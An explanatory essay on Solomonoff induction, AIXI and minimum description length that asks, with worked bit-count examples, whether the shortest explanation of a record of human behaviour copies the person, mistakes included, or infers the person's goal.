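# Solomonoff induction, AIXI and learning from demonstrations: does the shortest explanation of human behaviour copy the human or infer human values?

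## What are Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It describes an idealised learner that considers every explanation a computer could run, gives shorter ones more weight, and predicts the next piece of data by averaging over those that fit the data so far. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed it as one of four models of induction, with few rigorous results. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, with making it precise around 1970. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the theory as a union of Bayesian probability and algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned the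 predictor into an agent, AIXI, which uses the same weighting to choose actions that bring reward. AIXI is the subject of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005).

Solomonoff induction and AIXI both favour short explanations. Given a long record of what a human did in various situations, such a learner might end up with a program that acts as the human would, mistakes included, one that pursues some goal as well as possible, or one that works out what the human wants. The outcome depends on how long each program is and how well it fits the record, so we first need exact definitions of length and fit.

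### Measuring simplicity by program length

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can take a coded description of any other machine, followed by that machine's input, and produce the output it would have produced. A laptop running a Lisp interpreter is an everyday example. We fix one universal machine, $U$, whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s.

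The theory needs these programs to be prefix-free, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 11} qualifies. The set {0, 01} does not, because a machine that has just read a 0 has no way to tell whether the program is over. The requirement looks fussy, but it is what lets program lengths act as probabilities. Read each program $p$ as the start of a binary fraction, so that it covers all the numbers between 0 and 1 whose expansion begins with $p$. That interval has width $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. No two intervals overlap, since no program begins another, so the widths add up to at most 1. (This is Kraft's inequality.)

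The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p): U(p)=x\}$$

A different universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$.

A million-bit string that repeats "01" has a short program, which needs only a fixed instruction to repeat "01" and the number 500,000, which takes fewer than 30 bits to encode. For a string produced by a million coin flips, a program that prints the string verbatim takes about 1,000,040 bits plus a constant, and almost certainly no program is much shorter. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

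A string can look random and still have low Kolmogorov complexity. The binary digits of π look like coin flips, but a short program can print a million of them. For very short strings, comparing the length of the program with the length of the string means little, because the fixed overhead outweighs any saving.

$K$ extends from strings to anything a program can compute. For a probability distribution $\mu$, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities $\mu$ assigns.

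### From programs to predictions

Suppose data arrive one symbol at a time. A hypothesis $\nu$ is any computable rule that gives a probability to each possible next symbol after any string of past symbols. Multiplying these probabilities along a string $x$ gives $\nu(x)$, the probability of the whole string under that hypothesis. A rule can be deterministic, such as "repeat 01 for ever", which gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, or noisy, such as the rule for a coin that lands heads a third of the time.

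Each hypothesis starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so one extra bit of program halves the weight. The universal mixture is the weighted sum

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

and the forecast for the next symbol $s$ is $\xi(xs)/\xi(x)$. This is Bayes' rule in compact form. After each symbol, multiply the weight of every hypothesis by the probability it gave to that symbol, rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and average the forecasts using the new weights. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the lecture slides that go with the book, traces the recipe to two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations, and Occam's preference for the simplest.

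A toy version with three hypotheses fits on one page. The program lengths here are invented, and the data are the six symbols 010101.

| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Probability of 010101 | Product | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/37 (2.7%) |
| Alternate 0 and 1 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 32/256 | 32/37 (86.5%) |
| Alternate for six symbols, then only 1s | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 4/256 | 4/37 (10.8%) |

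The products sum to 37/256, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. For the seventh symbol, the alternating rule predicts 0 with certainty, the third rule predicts 1 with certainty, and the coin gives each a probability of ½. The mixture therefore predicts 0 with probability (32 + ½)/37, or about 88%.

The coin started with twice the weight of the alternating rule and lost its lead because it fitted the data badly. The third hypothesis fitted perfectly, and it still trails the alternating rule by a factor of eight, as it did at the start, only because its program is longer. If the seventh symbol is 0, the third hypothesis drops to zero weight for good and the alternating rule rises to 98.5%. If the symbol is 1, the alternating rule drops to zero and the third hypothesis rises to 89%. Hutter uses a well-known example from philosophy with the same structure. On one theory,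 all emeralds are green, and on its rival, they are green until 2020 and blue thereafter, so data from before 2020 fit both theories equally well.

Solomonoff induction often appears in a second form. Feed $U$ an endless series of fair coin flips as its program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that the output may continue after $x$, and the sum counts each program only up to the point where it has printed $x$. $M$ agrees with the mixture to within a constant factor, provided the mixture covers a slightly wider class than the computable distributions. The wider class also includes rules whose probabilities a computer can only approximate from below, and rules that give the possible next symbols a total probability of less than one because some programs stop printing. Levin's framework needs the wider class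 because, as Sterkenburg explains, a program can list all its members, but no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else.

### Why the total error is finite

Measuring the predictor's mistakes takes one more definition. The KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, taken under the first:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

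The divergence is zero when the forecast matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and the forecast is 90% heads, the divergence is about 0.51. If the forecast gives probability zero to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

Suppose now that some computable distribution $\mu$ really generates the data. Then $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, and $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ is one of the terms in the sum. All the other terms are zero or more, so for every string $x$

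$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property is called dominance. Whatever the data, the mixture's probability for them is lower than the true probability by at most the fixed factor $2^{K(\mu)}$.

The error bound follows in a few lines. Rearrange dominance and take logarithms to get $\ln\,[\mu(x)/\xi(x)]\le K(\mu)\ln 2$. That holds for each string of length $n$, so it also holds for the average over such strings under $\mu$, and this average is the KL divergence between the truth and the mixture on the first $n$ symbols. The probability of a string is a product of next-symbol probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one piece per step. Write $d_t$ for the KL divergence between the true and the predicted distribution of symbol $t$, given the symbols before it. Then

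$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[d_t]\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound covers the infinite future. It holds exactly for weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and up to an additive constant for $M$.

If the shortest program for the true distribution is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's total expected divergence is at most 693, however long it runs. A steady loss of 0.01 per step would reach this limit in about 69,000 steps, so the forecasts have to converge on the true probabilities. For binary data, the squared gap between the true and the predicted probability of a 0 is at most half of $d_t$, so the expected number of steps on which the prediction is off by more than ten percentage points is below 35,000. Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* says that a single universal prior can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

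The bound limits the total error but doesn't determine when errors occur. Hutter says that one cannot tell which steps contain the large deviations, so a bad forecast can follow a long run of good ones. He also gives a related bound on future errors, in which the shortest program for $\mu$ may use the history so far as input. If the history already contains most of the information about $\mu$, little error remains.

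The derivation also assumes that the truth is computable and that the data come from it. Sterkenburg gives a version that drops the assumption about the source of the data. It scores each predictor by logarithmic loss, which is minus the log of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in its pool by at most minus the log of that predictor's starting weight. With the weights above and base-2 logarithms, this bound is the predictor's $K$, in bits. The guarantee is then only relative, so if every predictor in the pool does badly, the mixture may do badly too.

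### Keeping one hypothesis instead of all

Averaging over infinitely many programs is unwieldy, and a cruder rule keeps a single hypothesis. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, selects the one for which the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help are shortest together:

$$\nu_{\text{MDL}}=\arg\min_\nu\{K(\nu)-\log_2\nu(x)\}$$

The second term is the length of the encoded data, because a hypothesis that gives the data probability $2^{-k}$ can be used to encode them in about $k$ bits. In the toy example, the total is 2 + 6 = 8 bits for the fair coin, 3 + 0 = 3 for the alternating rule, and 6 + 0 = 6 for the rule with the switch. MDL picks the alternating rule and predicts a 0 with certainty, whereas the mixture gave it a probability of 88%.

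That overconfidence can greatly increase prediction error. Hutter cites a bound of $8\cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$ on the total expected squared error of MDL, against $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for the mixture. When $K(\mu)$ is only 20 bits, the bounds are about 8.4 million and 14. The MDL bound is tight, so the gap reflects a real difference in worst-case error, though MDL does as well as the mixture for smooth families of hypotheses with continuous parameters. "The shortest explanation of the data" strictly refers to the MDL choice. Under the mixture, a hypothesis that fits equally well but is one bit longer gets half the weight of the leading one.

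### AIXI: adding a reward

Unlike the learner described so far, which only watches, an agent also takes actions that change what it sees next. Hutter models this as a series of cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. People have policies in this sense, as machines do, and any computable policy has a Kolmogorov complexity.

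If the agent knew the probabilities that govern its environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation, however long. AIXI handles an unknown environment by putting a universal mixture in the place of those probabilities. In words, it takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward up to some final cycle $m$, where each environment program consistent with the history counts in proportion to 2 to the minus its length. As a formula:

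$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all environment programs $q$ that respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly this series of observations and rewards. AIXI learns because programs that contradict the past contribute nothing. The bracket is the reward still to come. The remaining sums average over what the environment might return, and the maxima pick the best action at each future step. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

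AIXI adds a goal to Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor assigns probabilities to outcomes without ranking any as better than another. AIXI uses the forecasts to choose actions that maximise expected reward. But the reward has to be part of the input, and an ordinary record of human behaviour contains only what the person saw and did. AIXI's formula therefore can't be applied to such a record as it stands, although Solomonoff's predictor can.

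Most of the guarantees for Solomonoff induction also fail to carry over from prediction to action. Hutter calls AIXI the most intelligent agent possible that is not built for a particular environment, but his measure of intelligence averages reward over all computable environments with the same simplicity weights that AIXI uses, so AIXI scores highest by construction. It is much harder to bound how much reward AIXI loses in a particular environment. Suppose that in one environment the first action 0 leads to reward forever and the first action 1 leads to none, while in another the reverse is true. Whichever action an agent takes first, it forfeits all reward in one of the two environments, even if it later learns which one it is in. Hutter lists such bounds among the core open questions about AIXI on his page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and offers 100 to 500 euros for progress.

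### Why anyone studies what no computer can run

None of these quantities is computable. For $K$, suppose that some program could calculate it. A slightly longer program could then search through all strings, find the first whose complexity is at least a million bits, and print it. This search program consists of the code for $K$, a loop and the number one million. If that comes to fewer than a million bits, it has just printed a string that no program so short can print. (If the code for $K$ happens to be very long, a larger target number gives the same contradiction.)

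The predictor fails for a related reason, which Sterkenburg takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. No computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and appending a symbol to which it assigned at most one half. This procedure is computable, so the sequence is too, and the predictor never learns it.

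AIXI contains the universal mixture, so it is also incomputable. Hutter's page for the 2005 book describes its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right action, though nobody can tell when they have settled. A comment in the forum thread *new intro textbook on aixi* claims only that a good approximation is computable in the limit, because two actions may have exactly equal expected reward, which makes comparing actions worse behaved than prediction.

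The usual defence is that an ideal can guide practice even if it can't be implemented. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour and approximate it with two standard algorithms. Context tree weighting averages efficiently over a restricted family of predictive models, and Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures instead of summing over all of them as AIXI would. Hutter reports that a single agent of this type, with no built-in domain knowledge, adapted to noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman.

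Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing that make the predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. And no approximation one can run learns every computable sequence, which was the ideal's main appeal. This seems right as a criticism of the theory as engineering advice, but it does less damage to its use as a thought experiment about simplicity. Without limits on computing, what a Solomonoff learner concludes from a record of human behaviour depends on the lengths of the rival programs and how well they fit the record, and dominance turns a claim about length into a bound on error.

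## Why would the shortest explanation of human demonstrations be to copy the human?

Suppose we have a long record of the situations one person faced and the action the person took in each. Any policy, from random choice to a full simulation of the person, can serve as an explanation of that record. A policy that differs from the person's will often give too little probability to what the person did, and describing those actions takes extra bits. The extra bits accumulate as the record grows, whereas the program for the policy only has to be described once. So on a long enough record, the shortest full description should use the person's own policy, mistakes included.

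### Counting the bits

Write $a_t$ for the $t$-th recorded action and $h_{<t}$ for everything that came before it, including the situation the person faced. The total code length of a policy $\pi$ on a record of $n$ actions is

$$L_n(\pi)=K(\pi)+\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$$

This is the MDL score from the previous section applied to a policy, so an action the policy gave probability 1/16 adds four bits.

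The sum covers the person's actions but not the situations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build their imitator the same way. Each candidate policy can start with a weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus its program length, and the imitator multiplies that weight by the probability the policy gave to each action the demonstrator chose. What the environment did between those actions doesn't affect the weights, because an imitator doesn't need to learn how the environment works. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, show that their error bounds for MDL also hold in this setting, for any sequence of situations. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* instead mixes over programs that generate the whole history, so each program has to account for the observations as well as the actions.

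The table below compares four explanations of a person who always has 16 actions to choose from. All the lengths are invented.

| Explanation | Program | Bits per action | Total after 1,000 actions | Total after 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 100 | 4 | 4,100 | 40,100 |
| Follow a rule of thumb, loosely | 1,000 | 2.5 | 3,500 | 26,000 |
| The person's own policy | 8,000 | 1.5 | 9,500 | 23,000 |
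| Print the record from memory | grows with the record | 0 | about 3,500 | about 23,000 |

The rule of thumb needs one more bit per action than the person's own policy, but its program is 7,000 bits shorter. After 1,000 actions, its total description is still 6,000 bits shorter, and the two totals are equal after 7,000 actions.

The argument also applies to the last row. A program that prints the record needs no theory of the person, but it can be short only if it exploits the regularities in the record. Poland and Hutter prove, for sequences in general, that the shortest program that prints a sequence is as long as the best two-part description, to within a constant. Their construction orders all possible sequences and gives each a slice of the interval from 0 to 1, as wide as the probability that the chosen hypothesis assigns to it. A binary fraction inside a slice then identifies that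 slice's sequence. A memorising program built this way contains the person's policy plus a string of digits that records the particular choices. To predict action 10,001, it needs more digits, which the record doesn't supply. Averaging over all the ways those digits could continue gives the same forecast as the policy.

### When a shorter rival loses its lead

Let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator's policy and $\rho$ a rival whose program is $D$ bits shorter. After $n$ actions, the rival's lead in total code length is

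$$L_n(\pi^*)-L_n(\rho)=D-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})}$$

The demonstrator's actions come from $\pi^*$, so the expected value of each term in the sum is the KL divergence between the two policies at that step, measured in bits. If it averages $d$ per action, the expected lead is $D-nd$, which reaches zero at

$$n=\frac{D}{d}$$

Suppose a rival explanation is 1,000 bits shorter but predicts each action 0.05 bits worse on average. After about 20,000 actions, the worse predictions cancel out its advantage in length. A 0.05-bit difference is small, equivalent to assigning 63% probability to one of two actions when the demonstrator takes each half the time.

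At the start, this rival has $2^{1000}$ times the weight of the demonstrator's policy. By action 20,200 it is expected to be ten bits behind, with about a thousandth of the policy's weight. If the rival's forecasts stay close to the true probabilities, chance gives this gap a standard deviation of about 54 bits at that stage, so the policy will usually overtake the rival within one or two thousand actions of the expected point.

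The argument is limited because $d$ is an average over the whole record. Suppose the rival matches the demonstrator except in one kind of situation, where it loses one bit, and that situation comes up once in 10,000 actions. Then $d$ is 0.0001, and erasing a 1,000-bit lead takes ten million actions. If the situation never comes up, $d$ is zero and the shorter program keeps its lead permanently, so unprecedented events need separate treatment.

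A wrong policy can also lead by luck, but a step in Poland and Hutter's proofs limits how likely this is. The likelihood ratio is the wrong policy's probability for the data divided by the true probability. The chance that this ratio ever reaches a value $c$, even in an infinite record, is at most $1/c$. This is because no history at which the ratio first reaches $c$ is the beginning of another such history, so the wrong policy's probabilities for these histories add up to at most 1. The true probability of each is at most $1/c$ of the wrong policy's, so the true probabilities add up to at most $1/c$. A wrong policy whose program is 20 bits longer than the demonstrator's therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever overtaking it. A wrong policy with a shorter program starts ahead, but the chance that it ever extends its lead by ten bits is less than one in a thousand.

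### Why the copy includes the mistakes

The same comparison of description lengths determines which of the demonstrator's habits end up in the program. Suppose someone writes "seperate" every time. A policy that spells well but allows for typing errors might give this spelling a probability of 1/128, so encoding each occurrence takes seven bits. If stating the habit in the program takes 60 bits, including it makes the total description shorter from the ninth occurrence on.

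The program represents random mistakes as probabilities. If the person misspells the word at random one time in 20, a program can do no better than assign the misspelling a 5% probability, and encoding each occurrence of the word then takes about 0.29 bits on average. A learner that acts by sampling from this forecast will misspell the word at the same rate.

If the demonstrator makes even one such slip, a deterministic policy that predicted a different action gets an infinite code length and zero weight, however short it was before.

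A noisy version of the same rule can still compete, though. It could follow the rule 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the other 15 actions, which takes few extra bits of program. Encoding a deviation then takes about 10.6 bits instead of infinitely many, and encoding each action that follows the rule takes about 0.015 bits. The crossover formula applies to this version. Goal-optimal rivals are serious candidates only in this noisy form, because people deviate from almost any exact rule.

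Cohen and colleagues point out that a learner can't learn from a random demonstrator by elimination, which means discarding every hypothesis that has made an error until the right one remains. In their toy example, an employee of a travel agency tells a restaurant team, for each of three clients, whether to look for each of four features, one of which is a Michelin star. Each candidate policy sets the probability of a "yes" to 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each of the 12 combinations of client and feature, so there are 531,441 policies.

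Suppose the employee asks for a star two times in three for one of the clients. Policies that always ask for one are ruled out the first time the employee doesn't, which happens on average at the third recommendation. Policies that ask one time in three are never ruled out, but they lose an average of a third of a bit per recommendation relative to otherwise identical policies with the right probability. After 30 recommendations they are about ten bits behind, so their relative weight has fallen by a factor of about a thousand.

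### What the error bound says about a human demonstrator

The error bound from the previous section covers all rivals at once, whereas crossover is the point at which one particular rival falls behind. Computing the bound requires $K(\pi^*)$, the length of the shortest program for a person's policy. Nobody knows this number, so we assume it is a million bits, about the size of a small photograph.

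The mixture's total expected divergence from the demonstrator is then at most 693,000 nats, even for an infinitely long record. This means the mixture needs at most a million more bits than the true policy to encode the person's actions, or 0.01 bits per action over 100 million actions. In Poland and Hutter's version of the bound, the expected number of steps on which the forecast for some action is off by more than ten percentage points is at most about 69 million, and the chance of more than a hundred times that many is below 1%. The bounds on divergence and forecast errors grow in proportion to $K$, so if a person takes ten million bits to describe, the imitator may need ten times as much data.

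The calculation assumes that a program can compute the probabilities of the person's actions. Poland and Hutter regard this as a very weak condition when the pool contains every program, though they warn that MDL can fail dramatically if the true process is missing from the pool. For the mixture, Sterkenburg's relative guarantee limits the loss in that case. Suppose no program captures the person exactly, but a program one million bits long comes within 0.001 bits per action. The mixture's extra code length is then at most a million bits plus 0.001 bits for each action. The imitator therefore does about as well as the best computable model of the person.

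The bound does not limit when the errors occur, and an example that Poland and Hutter construct for another purpose shows how late they can come. In a human version of the example, a person faces two buttons every day and always presses the left one. The learner considers this policy and 1,023 alternatives, under each of which the person switches permanently from the left button to the right on a different day. All 1,024 policies start with equal weight.

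On the first day, only one policy in 1,024 predicts a switch, so the mixture gives the right button a probability of about 0.1%. Each day without a switch eliminates one policy and raises the weight of those that remain, including the one that predicts a switch the next day. On day 1,023 two policies remain, and the mixture gives the right button 50%, after nearly three years of the left one. The total divergence is ten bits, the most the bound allows, and five of them come in the last 31 days. Equal weights make this a bad case. If the weights came from program length, "always left" would start several bits ahead of most policies that switch, because their programs have to specify the date.

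The bound covers the probabilities of all the actions at each recorded step, including those the person didn't take, but it also leaves out the predictions the learner would make after a history that never happened. An imitator that takes over from the demonstrator may soon face such a history.

### Keeping only the shortest explanation

The guarantees so far apply to the mixture. Poland and Hutter prove that a learner that keeps only the single shortest explanation also converges with probability one, though only with the exponentially larger error bound from the previous section. They distinguish two versions of this learner. Static MDL picks the policy with the shortest total code length and uses its forecast. Dynamic MDL finds the shortest description of the record extended by each possible next action, and compares the lengths. The earlier bound of $8\cdot2^{K}$ is for dynamic MDL, and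 the bound for static MDL is $21\cdot2^{K}$.

Poland and Hutter built the example with the switching rivals to show how errors of this order can arise. On each day up to day 1,023, one surviving rival predicts a switch that day, and its program is as short as that of "always left". Dynamic MDL therefore finds equally short descriptions for both buttons and gives each a probability of 50%. Its total squared error is about 512. The mixture's total is about 1.3, because it adds up the weights of all the surviving policies, and only one of them predicts a switch that day.

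The result on lucky rivals helps explain the gap. By that result, any single longer rival is unlikely to score better than the true program. But there can be around $2^K$ rivals about as long as it, and MDL goes wrong if any one of them happens to score better. If the program for a person is a million bits long, a guarantee of order $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is useless for any record that could exist.

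The worst case needn't be typical. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, where the policies are all biased coins, the total error is still exponentially large, but it builds up over an extremely long time from errors that shrink in proportion to $1/n$. They consider this tolerable in practice. They leave open which conditions guarantee fast convergence for general processes. Human behaviour is such a process, because each action depends on a long past.

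A learner can also forecast well without ever identifying the true policy. Suppose the demonstrator always presses left, and the true policy starts with a weight of 1/8 and a rival with 7/8. The rival gives the right button a probability of $2^{-t}$ on day $t$. It starts 2.8 bits ahead and loses less than 1.8 bits over the whole infinite record, because its errors shrink so quickly. MDL therefore keeps the wrong policy forever, though its predictions rapidly approach the truth. So even perfect forecasts on the record don't show that the learner has found the program that produced it.

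### The learner copies the process behind the record

The learner converges on whatever process produced the data, and a record of human actions has causes other than the human. Suppose a clerk writes down the demonstrator's actions and enters a wrong one 1% of the time. The process behind the record is then the person plus the clerk. If the clerk mistakenly enters an action that the person would never take in that situation, that single entry eliminates the person's true policy, just as one deviation eliminates a deterministic rival. The surviving policy includes the clerk's errors, so an imitator that samples from it will actually take a wrong action 1% of the time.

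The shortest program may have separate parts for the person and the clerk, but its code length doesn't indicate which part is the person, and its score depends only on how well it predicts the next entry. Someone who wants to remove the clerk and keep the person has to supply that distinction themselves.

Records from several people raise a similar problem. For example, a record might come from many doctors, half of whom always prescribe drug A for a certain illness while the rest always prescribe drug B. If the record keeps each doctor's decisions together, the best forecast starts at 50% for each drug and becomes certain after one prescription, which reveals the kind of doctor. An imitator that samples its first prescription from this forecast and then continues from its own history will behave like one consistent doctor. If the record is shuffled so that each prescription stands alone,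 the best forecast is 50% every time, and an imitator treating one patient over several visits would switch between the drugs at random. None of the doctors would do that, even though the imitator exactly copies the process that produced the shuffled record.

Selection has the same effect. If people publish only the chess games they are proud of, the learner copies play that is probably better than their usual standard. If people behave differently when watched, it copies their watched behaviour. Change over time is less of a problem. A policy can depend on the entire history, and Cohen and colleagues don't assume that the demonstrator stays the same, so a person who learns or grows tired still follows a single policy, though it may take a longer program to describe.

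### If a shorter policy fits, is it a better one?

A variant of AIXI based on the compression argument would need no reward. It would look for the best compression of a record of human actions and then act as that compression predicts. The alternative is a variant that first infers a reward function from the same record and then maximises it.

One objection to the imitating variant is that it can't outperform the human it copies. If it learned from every game the Go champion Lee Sedol played, it would at best play like him, and AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, would beat it easily. A learner that inferred the goal from the same games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, could learn to play better than he ever did.

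Go makes the alternative look better than it should, though, because its goal is so easy to write down that nobody needs to infer it. In an open-ended setting, nobody can write the goal down or easily check an inferred one, and a powerful optimiser would magnify any errors in the inferred goal. On that view, imitation gives roughly human results, while value inference might do much better or catastrophically worse. This disagreement is about which system to build, so even someone who wants superhuman performance can accept that the best-compressing policy is the human one.

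A reward function together with a procedure for pursuing it is itself a program that computes a policy, so the imitator's pool of hypotheses already contains it. If the most compact account of Lee Sedol's games combines a desire to win with limits on how far ahead he can read and a list of his favourite openings, the imitator will use that account to predict his next move. Requiring every hypothesis to have this form only removes candidates. It can't shorten the best description by more than a constant, and it may rule out the best one, so any case for the requirement has to rest on a purpose other than predicting the person.

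The remaining possibility is that the best compression is some policy $\hat\pi$ other than the human policy $\pi^*$. By definition $L_n(\hat\pi)\le L_n(\pi^*)$. This inequality compares totals, so $\hat\pi$ doesn't necessarily have the shorter program. A longer program can also have the smaller total if it happens to fit the noise in the record. If $\hat\pi$ does have the shorter program, one might hope that it is an improved version of the person, with the errors smoothed away.

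The accounting so far does not support this hope. Before the crossover, $\hat\pi$ leaves out any feature of the person that takes more bits to state than it saves in describing the recorded actions, and the saving depends on how often the feature affected those actions. Consider a nurse who always checks for an allergy before giving a certain rare drug, and who also habitually misreads a certain rare label. Suppose that each habit takes 60 bits to state and that the record contains only two or three cases of each. The shortest description omits both habits, so the resulting policy is simpler than the nurse, safer because it does not misread the label, and more dangerous because it does not check for the allergy. After the crossover, $\hat\pi$ loses its lead if it differs from the person in a way that keeps affecting the recorded actions. A difference can last only if it affects the record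 too rarely or too weakly to use up the head start, and in that case the data give little or no evidence about which policy is better.

To show that the simpler policy is better, we would need a reason to expect dropping bits to remove mistakes before it removes good judgement. We would have one if competent behaviour followed from a short statement of a goal, and human errors were a long list of exceptions to it.

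## Could optimal pursuit of a goal be a shorter explanation than human-like behaviour?

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect reward, rests on the idea that competent behaviour follows from a short statement of a goal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts from optimal behaviour and looks for a reward function that would produce it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function, and not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) says the whole field presupposes this. If it is right, the shortest explanation of what a person did might be perfect pursuit of a goal, with the person's limitations left out.

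### Why a goal can be shorter than a list of actions

Traffic differs on every trip, so a recorded path down a motorway is little use the next day, while "avoid collisions and keep to the right" still applies. Abbeel and Ng tried inferring goals like this from demonstrations in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. For each style, their algorithm found weights on 15 features, such as the current lane and the distance to the nearest car, and a planner using only those 15 weights reproduced the style in broad outline. This was about as favourable a case as one could pick, because the driver was acting out simple goals chosen in advance.

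Their other experiment lets us roughly count the bits needed to describe the expert's behaviour and the reward. An agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. Writing down the best of four moves for every cell takes 32,768 bits. Writing down the reward takes about 80 bits, of which about 30 specify which blocks carry a reward and about 50 give their weights, assuming roughly six weights at eight bits each. A learner that inferred the reward came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations, while one that copied the expert in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more.

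That comparison flatters rewards in two ways. Abbeel and Ng gave the learner a planner and the rules of movement for free, and the copying learner could only memorise. For a universal predictor, the planner and the environment count towards the length of the program. If $\pi_R$ is the optimal policy for a reward function $R$, then

$$K(\pi_R)\ \le\ K(R)+K(\text{planner})+K(\text{environment})+c$$

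where $c$ is a small constant for joining the parts. A table of optimal moves may fill a book, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low if the goal, the planner and the environment are all simple. The inequality covers optimal policies only. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and according to The Gradient they named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for further research.

Even for defining tasks, the claim has exceptions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation, cannot express some tasks. Suppose the task is to pass two junctions on the same side, either left both times or right both times. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then each side is optimal at each junction, so switching sides is optimal too. A reward that depends on the whole history can rule out switching, but such rewards become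 harder to learn as histories grow. People have many habits of this kind, where consistency matters more than the option chosen.

### Counting the bits in a maze

Suppose a maze has one target cell, and every other cell has exactly one best move out of four. The walker can see the walls, so they are part of the situation and the explanation doesn't need to describe them. A planner that searches for the shortest route takes 500 bits to describe (an invented figure), and naming the target takes a few more.

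| Size of maze | Table of moves | Goal plus planner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 128 bits | 506 bits |
| 16 by 16 | 512 bits | 508 bits |
| 32 by 32 | 2,048 bits | 510 bits |
| 128 by 128 | 32,768 bits | 514 bits |

In the smallest maze, the table is shorter than the planner. The planner is shorter only when there is enough behaviour for it to explain, and its advantage grows when the walker has several targets. Twenty targets in the 32-by-32 maze take 700 bits with a planner and 40,960 with tables.

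Suppose a person walking the 32-by-32 maze takes a wrong turn in 50 of its 1,024 cells, always the same one in a given cell, and no rule connects the 50 cells. Listing the cells takes about 284 bits, and recording the wrong turn made in each takes another 79. Describing the person's policy then takes about 873 bits, 363 more than perfect navigation.

The main competing explanation is again the noisy version of the optimal policy, which here makes the best move 95% of the time and divides the other 5% among the three remaining moves. If the person visits all cells equally often, encoding their moves under this explanation takes about 0.36 bits per move.

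| Explanation | Program | Bits per move | Total after 500 moves | Total after 5,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of the person's moves | 2,048 | 0 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Goal and planner, with random errors | 510 | 0.36 | about 690 | about 2,300 |
| Goal and planner, with a list of the person's mistakes | 873 | 0 | 873 | 873 |

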